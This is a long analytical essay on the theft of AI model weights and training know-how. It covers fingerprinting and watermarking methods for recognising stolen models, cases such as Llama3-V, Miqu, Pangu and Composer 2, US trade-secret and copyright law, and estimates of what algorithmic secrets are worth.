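An owner that has planted no signature in its model can look for natural ones in the suspect model's answers. Some methods compare the two models' replies to a standard set of prompts. Others, such as TRAP, use the owner's copy of the weights to search for prompts that should get an unusual answer from that model and its descendants. In *CTCC*'s experiments, one method of this second type, ProFlingo, worked better after fine-tuning or merging than after pruning.

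Similar answers are weaker evidence of copying than similar weights are. Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token predictions and found that CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two unrelated models did. Conversely, Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models developed separately give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

Distillation makes natural signatures harder to interpret. A model trained on millions of another model's answers would probably pick up some of that model's habits, and the owner of the original might mistake this for theft of the weights. Secret triggers are better evidence of theft because a distilled model is unlikely to learn the response to a prompt that its makers never sent to the original. If a rival's model gives the expected response to many of the triggers, the rival probably has the weights.

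### A mark that identifies the stolen copy

A *forensic watermark* is a message that the owner hides in a model's weights before any theft by slightly changing some of them. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit watermark, which is long enough to record when and where the owner made a particular copy. They used an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a reader can reconstruct the message even if some bits have flipped, and spread the result across randomly chosen weights in a single layer. They also chose the changes so that fine-tuning would be unlikely to shift those weights in the opposite direction. The calculation took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip.

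They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens at a range of learning rates. Fewer than 3 percent of the hidden bits flipped, and they still recovered the message without error. A false match is almost impossible, because random bits would match a given 128-bit message only about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts.

This is good evidence that a watermark survives light fine-tuning, but Llemma's extra training was 625,000 times longer. Brown and colleagues tested one layer, assuming that others would behave similarly, and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Pruning the model, merging it or compressing the file to smuggle it out would change the weights in other ways, and a distilled copy wouldn't carry the watermark.

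A watermark can provide evidence that the other tests cannot. If an owner gives each data centre a differently marked copy of the model, the message in a stolen file shows which copy leaked and roughly when. It also shows which company copied the other, since a rival that had trained the model itself could hardly explain why the file contained another company's message. But the owner can read a watermark only from the file, so if the rival merely sells access to the model, the owner needs a leak, a cooperative insider or a court order to get the file.

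### Copies that outsiders found

In 2024 it emerged that Stanford's Llama3-V was a repackaged version of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from China that handles images as well as text. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the evidence included a test in which the model had to convert rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, into modern characters. Few developers would train a model to do this, so the inscriptions worked like triggers, although nobody had planted them for that purpose. Zhang and Goldstein caution that this approach depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and that outsiders may not know which to try.

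Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, a leaked file from the French developer Mistral, with Meta's Llama 2-70B. The comparison gave a p-value below 10^-307, while two other models with the same architecture gave 0.571 and 0.539. This confirmed that Miqu descended from Llama 2. When both files are available, a comparison can quickly establish whether one model descends from another.

A dispute about Huawei was harder to resolve. On 4 July 2025 a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper alleged that Huawei had used *upcycling*, which means converting an ordinary network into a mixture of experts and then training it further. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parts for each token.

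Their test, which appears as PDF in the table above, uses four attention matrices in every layer. These control how the model relates tokens in a text to one another. For each matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of its numbers, which gave them four curves from the first layer to the last. They put the curves on a common scale and correlated one model's curves with the other's. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found close similarities between models with a documented relationship, including one that a developer had made by upcycling.

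Huawei denied the accusation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes Huawei's research division as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei said it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had followed open-source licences and labelled the code it reused. This is a reasonable answer, because a company can reuse another company's code without copying its weights.

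Some commentators objected that standard deviations are not enough to show that one model came from another (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*). The objection is reasonable because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Each curve therefore contains fewer independent observations than it has layers, and two smooth curves can correlate well by chance. Yoon and colleagues' comparisons within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below the figure for Pangu.

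Later research partly supported the method, which found 99.2 percent of the related pairs on LeaFBench, as the table shows. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested it and other methods on more than 110 pairs of models. The method gave high scores to models with a shared base, but its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen is therefore a good reason to suspect copying, but it falls well short of the near-certainty that the best weight tests can provide.

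In 2026 a much simpler clue revealed the origin of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor launched it on 19 March without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that within a day a developer debugging requests to Cursor's API noticed an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), and it later described the method in a paper.

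VentureBeat reports Cursor as saying that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. On those figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing power to change the model as Moonshot had used to make it. Few fingerprint experiments involve nearly that much retraining, and planted triggers might not have survived it. Instead, a forgotten label revealed the Kimi base. A rival hiding a stolen model would presumably be more careful with names, but it would also have to keep its own engineers quiet.

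In all four cases the original model was open-weight, so anyone suspicious could compare the copy with it. For Llama3-V, Miqu and Pangu, the suspected copy could be downloaded too. If a rival sold access to a stolen proprietary model, the public would have neither model's weights. Outsiders could still compare the two services' answers, but only the owner would know the triggers and hold the original weights.

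### What the owner has to do

An owner that wants to recognise its model through a rival's API has to plant the triggers before the theft, in every version worth stealing. It also needs proof that it planted them beforehand, because a dishonest company could search for prompts that make a competitor's model look like its own. *SELF* counts false claims of ownership among the attacks that a fingerprint should withstand. An owner could guard against suspicion of making a false claim by depositing a sealed, dated list of triggers and expected answers with a third party.

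A stolen model will be recognised only if somebody tests for it. Trying 20 prompts on every competing service costs very little, so an owner could do it routinely after each major launch. If the owner waited until it was suspicious, it might miss a copy whose performance was good but not startling. A rival could make detection harder by selling only to selected customers or by using the stolen model for only some requests, though both would reduce what it could earn.

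The premise that an owner would recognise its model is therefore strong if the rival publishes the weights, and reasonably strong if the rival sells access to a lightly altered copy and the owner planted triggers in the original. It is much weaker if the rival retrains the model heavily or the owner planted no triggers. Even then, the rival can't be sure it is safe, because it doesn't know how many triggers, if any, the owner planted or what they look like. A handful that survive retraining could be enough to expose it. A modest chance of discovery might deter a company with a lot to lose.

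None of this helps if the rival keeps the model for its own staff, because the owner then cannot send it prompts.

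## What does the law punish, and what does it let pass?

An owner that recognises its model in a rival's product still has to win in court to make the rival pay damages. In the United States, the main route is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a *trade secret*, information that is valuable because it is secret, sue anyone who misappropriates it. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the criminal offences. Both are in the same chapter of federal law, which WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, publishes in full.

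Both laws cover training methods as well as weights. But a rival with a stolen file faces much more legal risk than one that has hired a well-informed engineer, because a file leaves evidence that a memory doesn't, and American law, especially in California, makes it hard to stop people from changing jobs.

### Why stolen weights count as a trade secret

The chapter's definition of a trade secret covers "all forms and types" of technical information, however the owner stores it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A closed model's weights easily meet the value requirement. They stay secret when the developer sells access to the model, since customers see only its answers. Publishing the weights ends that secrecy, so the developer of an open-weight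 model can't use trade-secret law against people who download it.

What counts as reasonable protection depends on the circumstances. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, mentions tiered access, encryption, monitoring for extraction and confidentiality agreements. A developer that let thousands of employees copy the full weights might struggle to persuade a judge that it had tried to keep them secret. Giving fewer people access, as Nevo recommends, therefore makes a leak less likely and helps the owner in court.

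The owner must also show that the rival acquired, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully. Improper means include theft, bribery, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, so hacking a server and paying an employee both count. The rival must also have known, or had reason to know, where the weights came from. It could dispute this if a contractor supplied them under a false description, but a company that builds frontier models would find it hard to explain why it hadn't asked about their source.

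A company breaks the law by knowingly acquiring stolen weights, whether it sells access to them or keeps them for its own staff. Internal use leaves the owner much less evidence to find.

### Prison and fines

To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must prove that the person intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The offence covers copying, sending, receiving, buying or knowingly possessing the stolen secret, as well as attempting or conspiring to do so. An executive who approved the use of a stolen model could therefore go to prison without ever touching the owner's computers. Economic espionage is a separate, more serious offence that applies when the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a company or agent it controls.

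| Offence | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | 10 years in prison, a fine under general federal rules, or both | $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater |
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | 15 years in prison, a $5 million fine, or both | $10 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater |

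For an AI company, the limit of three times the secret's value matters more than the fixed sums, because that value includes the research and other costs that the thief avoided. If a thief had saved the nearly $200 million that RAND gives as the cost of training Gemini Ultra, the maximum fine would have been nearly $600 million. A rival with a comparable model of its own would argue that it had saved much less.

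The chapter also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if an act furthering the offence took place in the United States. Copying weights from an American data centre would presumably count as such an act, wherever the buyer was, although prosecutors might never get the buyer into court.

A company using a stolen model also risks being reported by its own staff. Section 1833 protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected crime. Many engineers would need to work on a model before a company could sell access to it, and any who realised it was a competitor's could report it this way without committing a trade-secret violation.

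### What a civil court can order

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, a trade secret owner who sues can recover their losses plus any profit the rival made that those losses don't already account for. If the rival acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages, plus legal fees.

Suppose a rival made $300 million in extra profit from a stolen model and cost the owner another $100 million in lost business. Compensation would be $400 million, and the additional damages could bring the total to $1.2 billion. A company that cared only about money would still expect to profit if it thought the owner had less than a 25 percent chance of winning ($300 million divided by $1.2 billion). A $600 million criminal fine would lower that threshold to about 17 percent.

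Even these maximum awards wouldn't ruin a company that can spend nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, as Anthropic does. If recognition did ruin such a company, most of the harm would have to come from losing the product and from what came out in the lawsuit.

An *injunction*, a court order to stop doing something, could take the stolen model off the market. The rival's customers would have to move their software to another model at short notice, and some would not come back. To get an injunction, the owner must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that fairness between the parties and the public interest favour the order. Chambers notes that courts don't presume such harm. In exceptional cases, where a ban would be unfair, the court can let the rival continue and pay a royalty.

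State law may give an owner more time. Most states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which allows a court to continue an injunction after a secret has become public, for long enough to remove the thief's commercial advantage (Cundiff, 2017, *Getting the Remedy Just Right*). The federal law has no such wording, but it doesn't displace state claims, so an owner can bring both. The extra time would help the owner of a stolen training method if another company later published it.

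Court orders covering models other than the stolen one are potentially the most damaging and the least predictable. If a rival used a stolen model to write training data for its next model, deleting the stolen file would leave most of the benefit in place. The owner would therefore ask the court to order the rival to delete or retrain the new model as well. Chambers considers such orders possible but exceptional. A rival can't know how many generations of its own models a judge might include in the order, and losing its main model would be far worse than losing the stolen one.

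*Discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant records, also worries defendants. According to Chambers, an owner can demand source code, development records, training data and, where relevant, the weights. With the weights, the owner's experts could compare the models directly or read a hidden watermark, instead of relying on answers from an API. Both sides must preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, and judges can penalise a company that lets its engineers overwrite old *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model in training. Courts can restrict the records to outside lawyers and experts, so neither company's engineers need to see the other's secrets.

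In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order federal officers to seize property without warning the accused. The trade secret's owner must show, among other things, that the accused would hide or destroy the property if warned. A seizure must disrupt legitimate business as little as possible, so it is better suited to an engineer's laptop than to a competitor's data centre.

The owner of a trade secret has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A company that hid a stolen model for five years could therefore still face a claim.

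### The unsettled question of copyright

Copyright would give an owner a second claim. It would be simpler in some ways, because infringement doesn't depend on what the copier knew or on the work staying secret. But according to Chambers, as of mid-2026 no American court had squarely held that copyright covers model weights.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Developers choose the data and the method, but the US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and a client who does that isn't the author. The paper argues that the same reasoning could apply to training. It adds that weights are functional, and copyright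 doesn't cover processes, systems or methods of operation.

The best counterargument is an analogy to ordinary software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it, and a thief copies a weight file whole, just as a software pirate copies a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in that sense. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes the trainer an author.

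A company could train its model to memorise text it owned and then claim that the weights contained a copy of that text. Developers also have a reason to avoid this argument, because authors who sue AI companies make much the same claim about their own books, and a developer's win would help them. When copies of Meta's Llama spread online in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting them, but eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

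Owners of model weights may have better claims in Europe. The European Union has a separate right that protects databases if there was investment in obtaining, checking or presenting their contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* examines whether weights could qualify. British law recognises an author for computer-generated works, which might remove the American objection that no human wrote the weights.

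The gap in American copyright law does little to help a rival that takes the weights file, because trade-secret law already covers that. It is more helpful to people who download a leaked copy once the weights are no longer secret. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* see AI companies turning to trade-secret lawsuits, and the lack of other protection helps explain why.

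### Rediscovery, reverse engineering and changing jobs

A patent holder can stop others from using an invention even if they came up with it independently. A trade secret gives much weaker rights. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains that trade secret protection is easy to acquire but fragile, because anyone may discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product. The federal definition of "improper means" excludes both independent discovery and reverse engineering.

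If two companies separately find that a certain data mixture works well, both may legally use it. AI researchers read the same papers and run into the same problems, so independent discovery is a believable defence for many training methods. The defence fails for weights, because separate training runs don't produce the same numbers.

It is less clear how far the freedom to reverse engineer extends to AI models, so the legal risk of distilling a competitor's model is hard to judge. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Hrdy (2025) recalls asking a panel of trade-secret specialists in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT. Several of them laughed, but distillation has since made it a practical question. In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy (2025) notes that courts have treated scraping software to reach trade secrets as improper means, especially where the terms of use forbade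 it, and that they might take the same view of distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes a similar theory, that distillation extracts something the owner chose not to release. But Henderson and Lemley expect courts to throw out many of the terms that forbid competitors to train on a model's outputs.

People who change jobs are free to use the general skill and experience they gained in the old one. An engineer who has become good at diagnosing unstable training runs can do so for any employer. But the exact unpublished setting that prevents a particular instability may still be the old employer's secret. General skill and secrets are hard to separate in practice, because engineers acquire skill by solving specific problems.

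Many employers outside California rely on *non-competes*, contracts that bar someone from joining a competitor for a set time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most such contracts. It also rejects inevitable disclosure, a doctrine under which a company can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they can't help using the company's secrets. The doctrine is available in many other places, according to Tishler (2026) in *XAI V. OpenAI*. A California court refused to adopt it in 2002 because it would have amounted to a non-compete that the employee had never signed.

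Federal law has similar limits. An injunction under the Defend Trade Secrets Act cannot stop a person from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation "and not merely on the information the person knows". The order also cannot conflict with state laws that protect people's right to work. A judge can still act when files are involved. One temporarily barred an engineer accused of copying xAI's code from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its information.

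The hiring company has a further defence, because the owner must generally show that the company itself did something wrong, not just that recruits did before they arrived. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the judge in xAI's case against OpenAI held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. That leaves a rival considerable room to learn from its recruits, but it doesn't permit an interviewer to ask for a specific secret, which could count as persuading the candidate to break a duty of secrecy.

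English law makes leaving harder. Its courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. An employer can also put someone on *garden leave*, paying them through a long notice period while keeping them away from work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used paid non-competes of up to a year for some of its British researchers. After a year away, a researcher would still remember a great deal, but their knowledge of the company's roadmap would be out of date and some of its best methods might have become public.

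### Two engineers, one employer

Suppose Maya and Daniel work for the same AI developer in California. Both have signed confidentiality agreements, and both leave for the same rival.

Maya copies the weight file before she leaves and gives it to her new employer, a rival that knows where it came from. The rival has acquired a trade secret by improper means, even if it never runs the model. Maya and the managers who accepted the file may also have committed a crime. The developer can look for the copying in its access logs. If the rival sells access to the model, the developer can use its secret triggers to test it, and matching answers would give the developer specific facts for a complaint. The developer would then obtain the file through discovery, and comparing the weights could establish within minutes where it came from.

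Daniel copies nothing, but he remembers that his old team spent two months on a data mixture heavy in computer-generated maths problems, which made the model worse at writing. When his new colleagues propose something similar, he tells them not to bother, and they cancel the trial.

Daniel may have broken the law too. Trade-secret law can protect *negative know-how*, the knowledge of what doesn't work, and the federal definition includes intangible information. Carrying a secret in memory doesn't remove its protection. If Daniel disclosed a specific result that he had a duty to keep confidential, and his colleagues had reason to know this, the developer could have a claim against him and perhaps the rival.

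But the developer would probably never hear about it. No file moved, and customers can't detect an experiment that the rival didn't run. Even if the developer reached discovery, it might find only a note that the team had chosen another mixture. It could question Daniel under oath, but it would first need enough facts to avoid having the lawsuit dismissed. If he had said only that too many artificial maths problems tend to hurt a model's prose, a court might well regard that as general experience.

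The same reasoning gives a rough ranking of how hard each kind of claim would be to prove:

| What the rival obtains | Does the owner have a claim? | How hard is it to prove? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Yes | Easy with the file, harder through an API, very hard if the rival keeps the model private |
| Training code | Yes | Often easy to show copying in discovery, hard to show anything from outside |
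| Spreadsheet of experimental results | Yes | Logs may show the copying, but its effect on a model is hard to trace |
| Remembered failure | Yes, if it is specific and confidential | Close to impossible unless someone talks |
| General skill and experience | No | There is nothing to prove |
| Method the rival found independently | No | The rival's own research records support its defence |

Owners can sometimes prove the use of know-how indirectly. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes WeRide v. Huang, a dispute over self-driving cars in which a new company showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after an employee's last day at WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. In other cases, the evidence was that the accused company had no earlier experience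 in the industry, or that its software had the same odd bugs as the owner's.

A frontier AI company can resist this kind of inference much more easily because it already has a large research staff and a record of regular improvements, so one more doesn't look suspicious. Beck Reed Riden similarly says that a stolen advance is hard to tell from an honest one when the whole industry is moving quickly. The owner of a secret must also identify it precisely. It can point to a weight file, but with know-how it has to separate its own discoveries from what everyone in the field knows.

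Daniel loses most of his advantage if he writes things down. If he had taken the spreadsheet of results, the developer could have found the download in its logs and the document on the rival's systems. He and anyone who knowingly accepted it would have faced the same penalties as for stolen weights. Even if the developer never showed that the spreadsheet had changed a model, knowingly acquiring the document would be enough for liability.

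Taking know-how is legally safer than taking weights only when people remember it or work it out again. People can remember a failed experiment, a promising idea or the outline of a roadmap, but nobody can memorise a complete training pipeline. A rival that wanted the whole pipeline at once would need code and documents, and the law would treat taking those as seriously as taking the weights.

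## How much is know-how worth compared with a finished model?

A rival takes more legal risk by stealing a weight file than by learning from what its recruits remember. It might accept that risk if the file were worth much more than the know-how, but the file probably isn't for a company that can already train frontier models. A stolen model loses its advantage within months, while a good training method improves every model the company trains until competitors have the method too. A single method is usually worth less than a whole model. Most of the value of know-how is in large collections of methods and results, which are also the hardest kind to carry away.

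### A model now or better models later

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it and make money from it without doing any research. The value of a stolen insight depends heavily on who has it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, because it doesn't come with a model to run. A thief without the computing power, data and engineers to train a model could still sell the insight to a better-equipped company, or use it to fix a particular weakness. For a thief that has all three, the researchers consider some insights more valuable in certain respects than any single model.

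One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses its scores as rewards to train the first model to give answers people would like. Someone who had learned the technique before its publication would not have had a model to sell, but they could have made any language model they trained, including every later generation, much easier to use.

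The example also shows that the value of know-how depends on timing. Researchers described the core of the technique in 2017, when no language model was good enough to benefit much from it. A thief who stole it in 2016 would have had a secret with little commercial value, and by the time chatbots made it valuable, anyone could read the paper.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list two properties that affect how much an insight is worth to a thief. *Transferability* is how easily it carries over to other model families, hardware, tasks or types of data. A trick for running one unusual architecture on one make of chip would help few competitors, while a better way to filter web pages could help all of them. *Shelf life* is how long the insight keeps its value, which can be anywhere from weeks to years, until a better technique replaces it or others discover it themselves.

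### How fast training methods improve

One way to put a number on know-how is to ask how much less computing power developers need each year to get the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard equation that relates a model's error to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from results. A bigger model or more data makes the last two terms smaller. Better methods can do the same without increasing either, so Ho and colleagues treated each year of progress as if it multiplied N and D by fixed factors. They fitted the resulting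 equation to results from about 231 language models.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which makes training about 2.7 times as efficient each year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 times down to 1.8 times. Growth in computing power contributed even more to performance, so a thief who had every secret but few chips would still fall behind.

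*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate in *The Price of Progress* of about threefold, which correspond to halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. These figures support each other less than they seem to, because Ho and colleagues measured progress in training models and *The Price of Progress* measured progress in running them. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much wider range, from several-fold to possibly tenfold or more a year. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

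Most of the measured gains came from two advances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from the "Chinchilla" result, which corrected how developers divided computing power between a bigger model and more data. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022, so nobody had to steal either. The historical rate is therefore evidence of how valuable know-how can be, but it doesn't measure how much of it companies have kept secret. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the leading companies had since stopped publishing their advances, and he expected their lead over everyone else to grow as a result.

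The same method can also be worth much more to a large developer than to a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a total gain of only about 7.9-fold over LSTMs at the performance level of a transformer trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, a tiny amount of computation by current standards. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A frontier company trains at the scale where such techniques help most, so it has more reason than a small company to want them.

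Data practices may be worth at least as much as ideas about architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public datasets drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the text that improved a model most.

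The two kinds of improvement were also largely independent. The sum of their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in the scores. This suggests that a rival could adopt another company's way of filtering data without adopting its architecture.

Patel and Han warn against applying their ratio to frontier models. A large model has room for a lot of mediocre text, so strict filtering may help it less, or even hurt if the developer has to repeat the remaining text many times. They also think that work on architectures and training methods mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible. As runs grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and chips can spend too long waiting for data. A comparison of small models doesn't capture the value of knowing how to prevent these problems.

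### What has happened since 2023

OpenAI's own figures suggest that pretraining has improved much faster in 2026. In November it published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

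Better know-how is only one possible cause, since a developer can also lower this number by using more computing power. gw (2026), in the forum thread *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and trained on computing power it had not yet been able to use. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, OpenAI had accumulated valuable methods long before customers could see their effects, and a thief in 2025 could have learned them during that time.

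In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining hardly changed on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts that it is.

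*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues deliberately left post-training out of their estimate, so their 2.7-fold figure excludes the know-how that mattered most in those years.

### Putting a price on a secret

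Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on computing power for training and learns a method that cuts the amount it needs by 5 percent. The method is worth $100 million a year to it until others find it. If s is the share saved, B the yearly budget and T the number of years for which the method stays secret, its value is about

V = s × B × T

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much computing power a larger amount of stolen know-how would save. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, a competitor whose methods are a year ahead needs about 63 percent less computing power for the same result, and one that is six months ahead needs about 39 percent less. They also calculate that Chinchilla cut the computing power needed at frontier scale by 50 to 75 percent.

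| What the company learns | Share of computing power saved | Value if secret for three months | Value if secret for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small improvement | 5% | $25 million | $100 million |
| All the methods of a competitor six months ahead | 39% | $195 million | $780 million |
| A finding like Chinchilla, at the low estimate | 50% | $250 million | $1 billion |
| All the methods of a competitor a year ahead | 63% | $315 million | $1.26 billion |

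In some ways, these estimates are upper limits. The company has to test each method before relying on it, may already have another that fixes the same problem, and can't immediately switch a whole training programme to a competitor's methods. But the estimates could also be too low, because a developer would probably spend the saving on a better model, which it would do only if it thought the better model was worth more than the money.

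The table makes Amodei's 2025 remark to CFR about "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" look plausible. The code for a 5 percent improvement can easily fit in a few lines, and at this budget the improvement is worth $100 million in a year. Chinchilla's main result, roughly that developers should train smaller models on more data than they had been, fits in one sentence and would have been worth several times as much to a company with this budget. Amodei gave no calculation for his figure, and he was a chief executive asking for government help against espionage.

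Bigger budgets make the same method more valuable. In the same interview, Amodei said that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year, even as the cost of a given level of intelligence fell fourfold. If the company's budget grew that fast, a 5 percent saving would be worth $1 billion the following year, provided the method still worked at the larger scale and nobody else had found it. A stolen model would lose value over the same year as the cost of matching it fell.

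But a 5 percent improvement is small compared with the general rate of progress. If efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, developers become 5 percent more efficient about every 19 days. A company would need roughly 20 such methods, with independent effects, to gain a year. A single overheard trick is therefore unlikely to change who leads, and a rival trying to catch up would need a steady supply of tricks or one of the rare big ideas.

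Aschenbrenner's much higher estimate depends on a lead of several years. He wrote in 2024 that American algorithmic secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power to China, while export controls had raised Chinese companies' computing costs by perhaps a factor of three. He assumed progress of about threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage would take about two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage about four. Gaps that large could exist between countries if the leaders kept their secrets. Companies competing for the top position are more often months apart, and a six-month lead is worth only a factor of about 1.6.

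On generous assumptions, a large company could earn hundreds of millions of dollars more in a good quarter by selling access to a stolen frontier model. The full set of methods from a competitor six months to a year ahead would be worth a similar amount over three months. After a year, the methods would be worth several times as much, while the stolen model would probably have to compete with free alternatives. The comparison would change if the stolen model could do research for its new owner.

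Methods are worth most to a company that has a large budget but is somewhat behind, which describes many rivals fairly well. The weights are worth most to a thief that couldn't have trained a comparable model at all, because the thief saves the whole cost of training. A rival whose methods are already as good as its competitor's would gain little from stealing either.

### The price of finding out what fails

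A company can also save a great deal by learning what not to try. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 excluded its ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. A developer may run many of these for every change that reaches the finished model, and nobody outside the company sees the unsuccessful ones.

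Suppose a developer spends $100 million testing 20 ideas at $5 million each, and two of them work. A rival that learned which two worked could confirm them for $10 million and save $90 million. A rival that learned only that 12 of the ideas had failed would still save $60 million, because it would have only eight left to test. Either rival would also save time, which may matter more than money if its researchers are waiting for chips.

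A thief could learn very little of this from the weights, because they don't record most of the alternatives the developer rejected. So even a small spreadsheet of experimental results, or an engineer like Daniel who remembers them, could be valuable to a competitor.

Negative results can also mislead. Davidson notes that some techniques help little or even hurt at small scale and become useful only as training runs grow. An idea that failed in a small trial at one company might have succeeded in a larger trial, so a rival that heard only "we tried that and it didn't work" could drop something valuable. To use the result safely, the rival would need to know how large the trial was, what else was in the training recipe and why the team thought the idea had failed. People who ran the experiment may remember this even if nobody wrote it down.

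### When the written recipe isn't enough

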